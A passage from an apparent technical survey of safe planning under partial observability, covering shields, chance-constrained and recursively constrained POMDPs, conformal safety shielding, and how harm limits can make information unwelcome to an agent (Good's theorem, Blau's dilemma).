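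The shield that Junges and colleagues propose tracks the agent's current support and permits an action only if every support that might follow is in the winning region. An agent could obey the shield and still stay in the region forever without reaching the goal. They prove that it will reach the goal with probability one if it keeps trying every permitted action, as an agent that randomises does. An agent that only has to avoid bad states doesn't need to meet this condition.

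The number of supports grows exponentially with the number of states that look the same to the agent, so twenty such states have more than a million non-empty subsets. Deciding whether a belief is winning is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. A winning policy may also need exponential memory.

Strict exclusion for visible states starts with every state and removes the bad ones, so nobody can safely use the result until the algorithm has finished. Junges and colleagues instead build their region from below, with a solver for logical constraints:

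1. The solver looks for a simple policy, one that depends only on the current observation, that wins from some new support.
2. The algorithm adds the supports from which this policy wins to the region.
3. It gives the solver a "shortcut" action that counts as reaching the goal from any of these supports, because the agent could follow the known policy from there.
4. It repeats the search until the solver finds nothing new.

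Shortcuts let the algorithm combine simple policies into more complex ones. In a small maze from the paper, three cells look identical. An agent that might be in either of the outer two must first go north, then go south when it later reaches the middle one. No policy based only on the current observation can do both. Once the algorithm has found a policy that wins from the top corners of the maze, the agent can go north and then take the shortcut, which means switching to that policy.

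Every region the algorithm finds as it runs is safe to use, although the final one may leave out some winning supports. The algorithm saves space by storing only the largest supports, since every subset of a winning support is also winning.

The experiments compared this algorithm with a direct method that applies standard software to all the supports. Each run used one core of a laptop, with limits of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. The table shows five of the twelve problems.

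| Problem | States | Supports | Winning supports found | Time | Direct method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden obstacles, 6 × 6 grid | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 4.1 × 10⁷ | 2 s | 6 s |
| Hidden obstacles, 8 × 8 grid | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 30 s | Out of memory |
| Rover that must refuel | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 6 s | 219 s |
| Collecting rocks, 6 × 6 grid | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 753 s | Out of time |
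| Avoiding patrols, 7 × 7 grid | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 745 s | Out of time |

The new algorithm finished on all twelve problems and the direct method on three. If the designer only wants one winning policy from the start, the search can stop much sooner. In the patrol problem, this shorter search took 40 seconds, but the region it found contained only about 7 × 10¹⁰ supports, so a shield based on that region would block many more safe actions.

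Later methods aim to reduce the number of supports. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) builds a shield from smaller ones, each of which considers only supports of limited size. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) checks safety only a fixed number of steps ahead. The method works forwards to find the states that are possible after each history, then backwards to find the histories from which the agent can still stay safe. If the agent can't guarantee safety for that many steps, it can't guarantee safety for longer.

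Sometimes the agent can't reach any winning support, as when it has no way to rule out the crack. In that case, *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) has the agent aim for a belief with as much probability as possible on a winning support. For example, the belief about the unchecked container has 99% of its probability on a sound container. This method takes probabilities into account again, but not the amount of harm in the remaining 1%.

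### Search with sampled beliefs

An agent with a safe region still has to find a good policy within it. In large POMDPs, planners often choose one action at a time by simulating thousands of possible futures from the current belief. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* adds the winning regions of Junges and colleagues to POMCP, a popular planner of this type that stores a belief as a sample of possible states.

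In one example, a robot crosses a slippery grid. Each move takes it one cell with probability 80% and two cells with probability 20%. If the robot might be in the second or third cell of a row and there is an obstacle in the fifth, the shield blocks a move east because the robot could slide from the third cell into the obstacle.

A sampled belief can miss a dangerous state. If a container has a 1% chance of being cracked, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 includes no cracked containers, and the shield would then treat the container as certainly sound. The experiments began with samples of 10,000, which make such a miss virtually impossible at a 1% risk, but a one-in-a-million fault would still be missing 99% of the time. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* acknowledges the problem and relies on the sample being large enough. A designer could avoid it by tracking the belief's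 support exactly and using the sample only to estimate rewards.

The planner can apply the shield before the search, removing unsafe actions only from the current decision, or during the search, removing them from the simulated futures as well. If it checks only the current decision, it may overestimate the value of an action whose reward depends on later actions that the shield will block.

In the hardest refuelling problem, the unshielded planner visited unsafe states 192 times per run and had a return of −199. Both forms of shielding eliminated the unsafe visits, but the return was −248 when the planner checked only the current decision and 934 when it also checked the simulated futures. In a rock-collecting problem with 1.2 million states, shielding lowered the return. The unshielded planner made 1.9 unsafe visits per run and had a return of 1,008, while the better of the two shielded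 planners made none and had a return of 540. All figures are averages over ten runs.

Both of those problems were too large for the software to compute a single winning region, which it failed to do within an hour on three of the nine problems. The researchers instead divided each of the two maps into areas and computed a winning region for each area. This can exclude safe positions. For example, if a robot has just slid into a room and its only safe route goes back through the previous room, the divided calculation may treat its position as unsafe.

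### Why the numerical rules are harder

The belief rule and the start rule depend on exact probabilities, so a planner can't reduce the infinite set of beliefs to a finite set of supports. If plans may last forever, this makes some questions impossible to answer in general. A 1999 proof shows that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP without a time limit, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold.

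The proof starts from probabilistic automata, machines that read a string of letters and move randomly between states after each letter. No algorithm can always determine whether some string takes such a machine to an accepting state with a probability above a given threshold. An agent that receives no useful observations faces the same problem, with actions in place of letters and a plan in place of the string. The result also covers limits on total reward, average reward and the probability of entering a bad state, and approximate versions of these problems. Planning with a limit on expected harm is no easier, because expected harm equals the probability of failure when failure does harm 1 and success does none.

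If every plan stops after a fixed number of steps, there are finitely many possible histories, and an algorithm can in principle examine them all. But with three actions and four observations at each step, there are about 62 billion ten-step histories.

One way around this is to restrict the agent's memory. Ahmadi and colleagues use controllers with a fixed number of memory states. Such a controller and the POMDP together form a process with finitely many states, whose risk a computer can calculate. Their algorithm improves the controller step by step and can add memory where that reduces the risk. It gives an upper limit on the risk of the controller it finds, but can't rule out a safer policy. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) has the agent remember only a fixed number of its most recent actions and observations, and treats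 them as if they were the state.

### Limiting the probability of failure

A **chance-constrained POMDP** limits the probability that the agent ever enters a bad state. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) developed RAO\*, a search algorithm that finds the best deterministic policy for such problems over a fixed number of steps. They tested it on restoring power supplies and on autonomous science missions.

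The algorithm tracks the **execution risk** of a belief, the probability of failure from now on. If r(b) is the probability that the agent is already in a bad state, then

risk(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) · (average risk of the next beliefs, given no failure so far).

If the agent has a 1% chance of having already failed and, given no failure so far, a 2% chance of failing later, the total risk is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.98%. Conditioning on no failure so far prevents the planner from counting the same failure twice.

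To save time, RAO\* uses a quick estimate that never exceeds the true risk. If even this estimate is above the limit, the algorithm discards that branch of the search. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) point out in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* that an action that passes this test may still be too risky, so the planner has to check it again later.

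Another objection to chance constraints is that they average over future observations. Suppose two observations are equally likely, and the risk of a collision is 0% after one and 10% after the other. The average is 5%, so a 5% limit applied only at the start allows the plan, even though half of the time the agent will knowingly face a 10% risk. RAO\* partly avoids this by applying the limit again at every belief where the agent still has a decision to make.

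Zhitnikov and Indelman propose a constraint with two parameters, δ and ε. With probability at least 1 − ε, every belief the agent holds while following the plan must give a probability of at least δ that it is in a safe state. With δ = 95%, this constraint rejects the plan in the example if ε is 0 and allows it if ε is 50%. The designer can therefore use ε to limit how often observations may leave the agent less than δ sure that it is safe. In their simulations, planners with this constraint were much faster than a chance-constrained planner and collided about as often.

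### Applying the limit at every later belief

The same averaging happens with expected harm. In a **constrained POMDP**, the agent maximises reward subject to the start rule, which limits expected harm from the starting belief. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) shows what can result, using the example of a rover that has to choose between two tunnels.

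Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks does damage worth 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The limit on expected damage is 5, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. If the sensor reports rocks in tunnel A, the expected damage there rises to 8, and if it reports none, the expected damage falls to 2. The two reports are equally likely, so a rover that always takes tunnel A has an expected damage of 5, which is equal to the limit. The best policy under the start rule is therefore to enter tunnel A even when the sensor reports rocks.

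Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". It is the same inconsistency as in a constrained MDP. Here, though, the agent doesn't need to randomise, because the sensor's errors have the same effect.

Their **recursively constrained POMDP** applies the limit after every history the agent might experience. If c is the limit on the whole plan, the policy must satisfy

expected cost so far + expected cost still to come ≤ c

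at every later belief. (This is the version without discounting.) The agent therefore has a harm budget, but can't divide it unevenly among the possible next beliefs. Every branch receives the same amount, the old budget minus the expected cost of the last action, so the rover can't use the savings from a good sensor report to pay for ignoring a bad one.

Ho and colleagues prove that Bellman's principle holds again and that some deterministic policy is always optimal. Randomising can't help, because the limit also applies after the agent has made its random choice. In the delivery example with a limit of 1, an agent could no longer choose randomly between the main road and the fast shortcut. It would drive slowly on the shortcut and earn 9.9.

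That result depends on when the modeller records the harm. Ho and colleagues record the expected harm when the agent acts, before it learns the outcome, so driving slowly counts as 0.698 whether or not the load then spills. If the modeller instead recorded a harm of 50 when the agent reached a visible spill, every plan that might cause a spill would break the limit, as under strict exclusion.

The experiments compared Ho and colleagues' algorithm, ARCS, with a leading method for constrained POMDPs, with and without replanning after each observation. A run counts as over budget if its expected costs so far exceed the limit. ARCS never went over budget. In the rock-sampling problems, the numbers give the grid size and the number of rocks.

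| Problem | Start rule: over budget | Reward | Start rule with replanning: over budget | Reward | ARCS: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 51% | 12.00 | 0% | 6.12 | 10.00 |
| Avoiding a tiger | 75% | −1.69 | 14% | −2.98 | −5.75 |
| Rock sampling (4, 4) | 51% | 10.43 | 78% | 1.68 | 6.52 |
| Rock sampling (5, 7) | 41% | 11.98 | 18% | 9.64 | 11.77 |
| Rock sampling (7, 8) | 36% | 10.78 | 20% | 11.17 | 6.61 |
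| Larger cave | 50% | 1.61 | 31% | 1.22 | 1.03 |

The standard favours ARCS, since the other planner was designed to meet the limit only on average. But replanning, the obvious remedy, didn't reliably keep that planner within budget, and it reduced the reward by almost half in the simplified cave. A planner that applies the limit from the start can choose a better first action, because its plan doesn't depend on later actions that the limit would rule out.

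Some of the reward that Ho and colleagues lose may be due to their algorithm, ARCS, rather than the stricter rule. When they raised the limit so far that it had no effect, ARCS reached a reward of only about 15 on the middle rock-sampling problem after 1,000 seconds, while the established methods reached 24. ARCS stores a separate plan for each history, while the other methods reuse what they learn about one belief for similar ones. If ARCS finishes, the policy it returns is guaranteed to respect the limit, but on some problems it may never finish.

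Applying a limit after every history is difficult even when the agent can see the state. In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) limit the expected harm still to come after each history and let the limit depend on the current state. For example, a designer could allow an expected harm of 50 after a spill but only 1 before it, so that an accident doesn't leave the agent without a permitted plan.

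In the main example, the process starts in one of two states with equal probability. Both lead to a third state, where the agent can earn a reward of 1 by causing 1 unit of harm. The limit on harm is 0 from the first starting state and 1 from the second. If its policy depends only on the current state, the agent must always refuse the reward, because it can't tell where it started. With memory, it can take the reward whenever it started in the second state.

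Gan and Mandal prove that even approximating the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it is unlikely to exist. When the policy can use memory, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal one in polynomial time that exceeds each limit by at most a chosen small amount. It avoids storing an action for every history by tracking a target for the reward and harm still to come, and splitting that target among the possible next states. Hidden states remain difficult because the algorithm's running time depends on the number of states, and a POMDP has infinitely many when its beliefs are treated as states.

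### A shield for imperfect perception

All these methods require knowing how likely each observation is in each state, or at least whether it is possible. For an aircraft that steers by camera, this would mean modelling every image the camera might record at each position on the taxiway. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by measuring how often the aircraft's neural network misjudges its position.

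The shield uses **conformal prediction**, a statistical method that turns the network's single best guess into a set of possible states. The designer chooses an error rate α and tests the network on images whose true state is known. The method then makes the sets large enough to contain the true state with probability at least 1 − α, provided new images come from the same distribution as the test images. The shield allows an action only if it would be allowed in every state in the set.

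An action is allowed in a given state only if, after taking it, the agent can keep the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps to at most λ. For agents that see their state perfectly, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the probability of failure within n steps is then at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, provided that the agent starts safely and always has an allowed action. This bound is weak unless λ is very small. With λ = 0.1 and n = 30, it is about 96%.

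There is no such proof when perception is imperfect, even for a single decision. The test images came from positions chosen at random, but a shielded agent visits some positions more often than others, so its sets may contain the true state less often than guaranteed. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shielded agent and repeating the calibration, but they leave this and any guarantee for a whole run to future work.

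Even correct sets would not protect the agent as well as the support rule does. First, the shield tests each state as if the agent will know its exact state from then on. It could therefore let the agent drive towards the two foggy junctions, because each is safe for an agent that can recognise it. An agent that cannot tell them apart could then arrive and have no allowed action. Second, the sets ignore the size of the harm. A set that always leaves out the cracked container is right 99% of the time, so it meets a 99% standard whether a leak would cause harm of 60 or 6,000.

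The experiments used a simulated robot in place of an aircraft, with 5,500 camera images, 15 possible positions and headings, and three steering actions. Scarbro and colleagues calculated the probabilities that, within 30 steps, the robot would fail by leaving the taxiway or turning too far, and that it would get stuck with no allowed action. The new shield generally led to fewer failures than a shield that used the network's best guess. When the sets were meant to contain the true state 95% of the time, the robot also completed more runs. At 99% and 99.5%, it failed even less often, but the sets became so large that it often got stuck and completed fewer runs than with the simpler shield.

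## When a harm limit gives an agent reason to avoid information

The belief rule excludes any final belief whose expected harm is above τ, so an agent can break the limit just by learning something.

The container with a 1% chance of a hidden crack would do harm 60 if it leaked. Before delivering it, the agent can run a free test that detects every crack but gives a false alarm for 10% of uncracked containers. The alarm therefore sounds with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 10.9%.

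| What the agent knows | Probability | Chance of a crack | Expected harm of delivering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 1% | 0.6 |
| Test, alarm | 10.9% | 0.01 / 0.109 = 9.2% | 5.5 |
| Test, no alarm | 89.1% | 0% | 0 |

The average over the two test results is still 0.6, because the test does not change the container. However, with τ = 1, the rule allows the agent to deliver an untested container but not one that has set off the alarm. If no permitted action remains after an alarm, the planner must also forbid the test, because it might lead to an excluded belief.

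If the agent can only deliver, it loses nothing by skipping the test, since the result could not have changed the plan. The rule does more damage when the agent has a partial remedy. Suppose a sealant would stop three leaks out of four. Sealing a container after an alarm would lower its expected harm from 5.5 to 1.4, which is still above the limit. Testing every container and sealing those that fail would have an expected harm of 0.15. The rule forbids this plan but allows untested delivery, which has four times the expected harm.

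Some sensors make the problem worse. If a pressure gauge has normally distributed noise and reads lower on average for cracked containers, a low enough reading can make the agent almost certain of a crack, even if only one container in a billion is cracked. Expected harm then rises above τ. If the agent would have no permitted action after such a reading, it may avoid ever looking at the gauge.

A limit on the belief before the observation would not give the agent reason to avoid information, but it is weaker. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) points out that such a limit constrains only the average of the beliefs that may follow. Its planner limits the beliefs both before and after each observation.

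### Good's theorem

An agent that maximises expected utility never has this problem. I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Let u(a, s) be the utility of action a in state s, and P(s, o) the probability that the state is s and the agent observes o. An agent that acts without looking can achieve

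max over a of Σ P(s, o) · u(a, s), summed over all s and o.

An agent that looks first can choose a different action for each observation, and achieves

Σ over o of [max over a of Σ P(s, o) · u(a, s), summed over s].

The second amount is at least as large as the first. After any observation, the agent can still take the action that looked best beforehand, and it may now see a better one.

In the leak test example, suppose delivery earns a reward of 10, while returning the container to the depot earns nothing and does no harm. A planner that subtracts 5 for each unit of expected harm values untested delivery at 10 − 5 × 0.6 = 7. If it tests first, it returns the container after an alarm and delivers it otherwise, which is worth 0.891 × 10 = 8.91. The test is therefore worth 1.91. If the planner subtracts only 1 per unit, it delivers even after an alarm, so the test is worth nothing.

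The proof assumes that the same actions are available before and after the observation. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* makes explicit that the agent chooses from the same list of acts whether it chooses now or learns something first. The belief rule violates this assumption because an alarm removes delivery from the list. Under the rule, with no penalty for harm, the agent earns 10 if it doesn't test and 8.91 if it does, so the free test reduces its earnings by 1.09.

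Wheeler describes a common view that apparent exceptions to Good's result involve a hidden drawback of learning. Here the drawback is that the agent loses permission to deliver. The designer's rule causes this loss, and a different rule could prevent it.

One can also treat the limit as part of the agent's preferences, so that the agent prefers any plan within the limit to any plan above it and ranks the permitted plans by reward. The list of actions then no longer changes, but the preferences break another premise, which Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, identify as the Independence axiom. Under this axiom, if two plans differ only in what the agent does after an alarm, the choice between them must not depend on what both plans do when there is no alarm. With a limit on the whole plan, it does. Delivering after an alarm adds 0.6 to the plan's expected harm, which is acceptable if the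 rest of the plan is harmless, but not if the agent will take a rough road when there is no alarm, which adds another 0.5.

People often violate Independence too. In the Allais paradox, most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, but they also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In each choice, the two options share an 89% chance of the same result. Ahmed and Salow show that someone with these preferences has reason, in at least one of the two choices, not to find out beforehand whether that shared result will occur. Iskandar (2026) notes in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* that Wakker concluded more generally that preferences that depart from expected utility can make information unwelcome.

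Good's proof also assumes that an agent knows exactly what it has observed. Ahmed and Salow give the example of an unmarked clock whose hand has 60 possible positions and can be read only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, a viewer can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the viewer will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the number is even, and will lose because 53 is odd. If the hand is at an even number, the viewer will lose a similar bet on odd, so it is better not to look. The leak test avoids this problem because the agent can tell whether the alarm has sounded.

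### Blau's dilemma

Operations researchers found in the 1970s that information can have negative value in chance-constrained programming. A chance-constrained program minimises a cost while meeting some requirement with probability at least 1 − ε. Küçükyavuz and Jiang mention uses such as limiting stock-outs in supply chains and lost data packets in communications networks. The leak problem has the same form, because an expected harm of at most 1 means a leak probability of at most 1/60, or about 1.7%.

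The dispute concerned two standard quantities, the **expected value of perfect information** (EVPI), which is the gain from learning the true state before deciding, and the **expected value of sample information** (EVSI), which is the gain from imperfect evidence, such as a test. For an expected-utility maximiser, EVSI is never negative and never exceeds EVPI. In *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, Blau (1974) gave an example of a chance-constrained problem in which both kinds of information made the decision maker worse off, and perfect information did so by more (0 > EVSI > EVPI).

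The leak problem can produce the same order. The table is for an agent that can't avoid seeing the result and must return the container whenever the expected harm of delivery is above 1.

| Free test | Chance of an alarm | Expected reward | Value of the test | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | – | 0.6 |
| Detects half of all cracks, no false alarms | 0.5% | 9.95 | −0.05 | 0.3 |
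| Perfect | 1% | 9.90 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Detects all cracks, 10% false alarms | 10.9% | 8.91 | −1.09 | 0 |

The perfect test is worth less than the one that misses half the cracks, because it more often reveals a crack that the agent would otherwise have been allowed to ignore. Every test reduces expected harm, but a planner that only has to stay within a limit is not rewarded for this reduction.

Charnes and Cooper, who had developed chance-constrained programming, were the first to reply. Their 1975 note, *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, separates the negative values from the reversed order. They also criticize Blau for moving on to broad philosophical objections without developing them.

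Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, were much more critical, calling chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". They compared it with stochastic programming with recourse, which models the corrective actions available once the uncertainty is resolved and the costs of those actions. A chance-constrained program may be mathematically equivalent to such a model without being economically equivalent, and they argued that replacing the recourse model with a chance-constrained one loses much of its practical usefulness.

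In the leak problem, a recourse model would need a penalty for a leak and another for a returned container. The agent would then minimise the expected total penalty, so Good's theorem would apply. A designer who uses a harm limit instead avoids having to set these penalties.

In *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* (1983), Charnes and Cooper argued that their critics had condemned a whole method because of one artificial example, which the critics had analysed wrongly. In *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984), Hogan and colleagues replied that this point was tangential and did not affect their conclusions.

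A separate exchange was about whether a suitable utility function could remove the dilemma. Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, took a Bayesian approach in which information has its usual value. LaValle (1987), in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, objected that introducing a utility function changes the problem being solved, so this result does not refute Blau's example. Jagannathan, in *Response*, gave a counterexample to a result LaValle had relied on. Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)*, reviewed the exchange and used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

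LaValle's main point holds for the leak problem whether or not the disputed result is correct. A penalty of 5 per unit of harm gives the test a positive value, but it also changes what the agent does after an alarm and why. A planner that must still obey the limit and gains nothing from reducing harm further loses 1.09 by testing.

### A permitted exit after bad news

With these rewards, any rule that allows untested delivery but forbids delivery after an alarm makes a free test lower the agent's reward. The agent can earn 10 by delivering without testing, but at most 8.91 if it tests.

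If the agent can always return the container, the planner no longer has to forbid the test. But returning it must also satisfy the limit after an alarm, when a crack is more likely. If a cracked container would leak at the depot and cause a harm of 12, returning it after an alarm would have an expected harm of 1.1, and the agent would again have no permitted action.

An exit makes the test permissible, but a reward-maximising agent still skips it because delivering without testing earns more reward. The designer could make the test compulsory, which would reduce expected harm from 0.6 to zero but lower reward by 1.09 per trip. That works only for tests the designer has thought of, and the agent would still have a reason to avoid any others.

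Another option is to keep the limit and also penalize harm below it. The agent then tests voluntarily if the penalty is above about 1.82 per unit of harm, but the designer must again decide how much reward a unit of harm is worth.

Lowering the limit can also help. If τ is below 0.6, the rule forbids untested delivery, so the agent can deliver only if it tests first. The test's value rises from −1.09 to 8.91. A harm limit can therefore make an agent seek information or avoid it, depending on whether the expected harm of untested delivery exceeds the limit. But with a lower limit, the same problem arises at smaller risks. With τ = 0.5, an agent facing a 0.8% chance of a crack would skip the test, because untested delivery would have an expected harm of 0.48, which is within the limit.

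### A limit only at the start

Under the start rule, which limits only the whole plan's expected harm, a free test can't make the agent worse off. The agent can plan to deliver regardless of the result, which gives the same expected harm of 0.6 and reward of 10 as having no test.

Ahmed and Salow defend a general principle of this kind, which they call Conditionality. Under this principle, a rational agent who can freely make an action depend on the answer to a question will do so, where ignoring the answer counts as one way of depending on it. The principle requires only that the agent rank the options consistently, so it holds even for people with Allais preferences. Iskandar proves a similar result for a cautious decision maker who judges each policy by its worst expected value over a set of plausible probability distributions. Such a person compares whole policies chosen before the information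 arrives, and perfect information never has negative value for them.

The start rule can also give the test a positive value without a jump. If 2% of containers are cracked, untested delivery has an expected harm of 1.2. Without the test, the agent can deliver only five times in six and earns 8.33. With the test, it can deliver every time there is no alarm and five times in six after an alarm, and it earns 9.80.

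The drawback is that the agent will deliver containers it knows have a substantial chance of leaking. In the original problem, it delivers every container that sets off the alarm, each with an expected harm of 5.5.

As in a constrained MDP, the agent must also stick to its original plan. If it sets a new limit of 1 after an alarm, it will refuse to deliver. Its decisions are then not **dynamically consistent** by the definition quoted in *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018). If it foresees that refusal, it has a reason to skip the test after all.

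The simplified cave problem of Ho and colleagues shows a similar effect. Their planner follows the stricter rule of applying the limit at every later belief, and it sends the rover into tunnel B before taking any reading, with an expected damage of 5. A planner that went for a reading and then replanned within the limit earned less reward, but its average damage was lower, at 3.25.

### Dividing a harm budget among the results

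An agent that keeps track of its remaining harm budget doesn't need to stick to an old plan. Suppose the budget is 1 and the alarm has a probability of 0.109. Delivery is harmless if there is no alarm, so the agent can assign no budget to that case and up to 1 / 0.109, or about 9.2, to the case with an alarm. Delivery after an alarm has an expected harm of 5.5, so the agent can run the test, replan with its new budget if the alarm sounds, and still deliver.

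*Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) shows how a planner can distribute risk in this way. The planner simulates possible histories, arranges them in a tree, and solves a linear program for the whole tree, so low risk in one branch can allow more risk in another. This requires dividing the budget unevenly between branches. Ho and colleagues give every branch the same remaining budget, which would be 1 after an alarm and would block delivery.

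An uneven budget gives no more protection after an alarm than the start rule does. The designer can cap the budget that any one result may receive, but a cap below 5.5 forbids delivery after an alarm and again leaves the agent worse off for testing. Zhitnikov and Indelman's constraint offers a different compromise by letting a plan lead to an unacceptable belief with probability up to ε. If the agent must normally be at least 95% sure that the container is sound, an ε of 10.9% is just enough to let it test and then deliver whatever the result. But the constraint ignores how far the agent's confidence falls below 95%, so it would treat an alarm that meant a 9% chance of a crack the same as one that meant a 90% chance.
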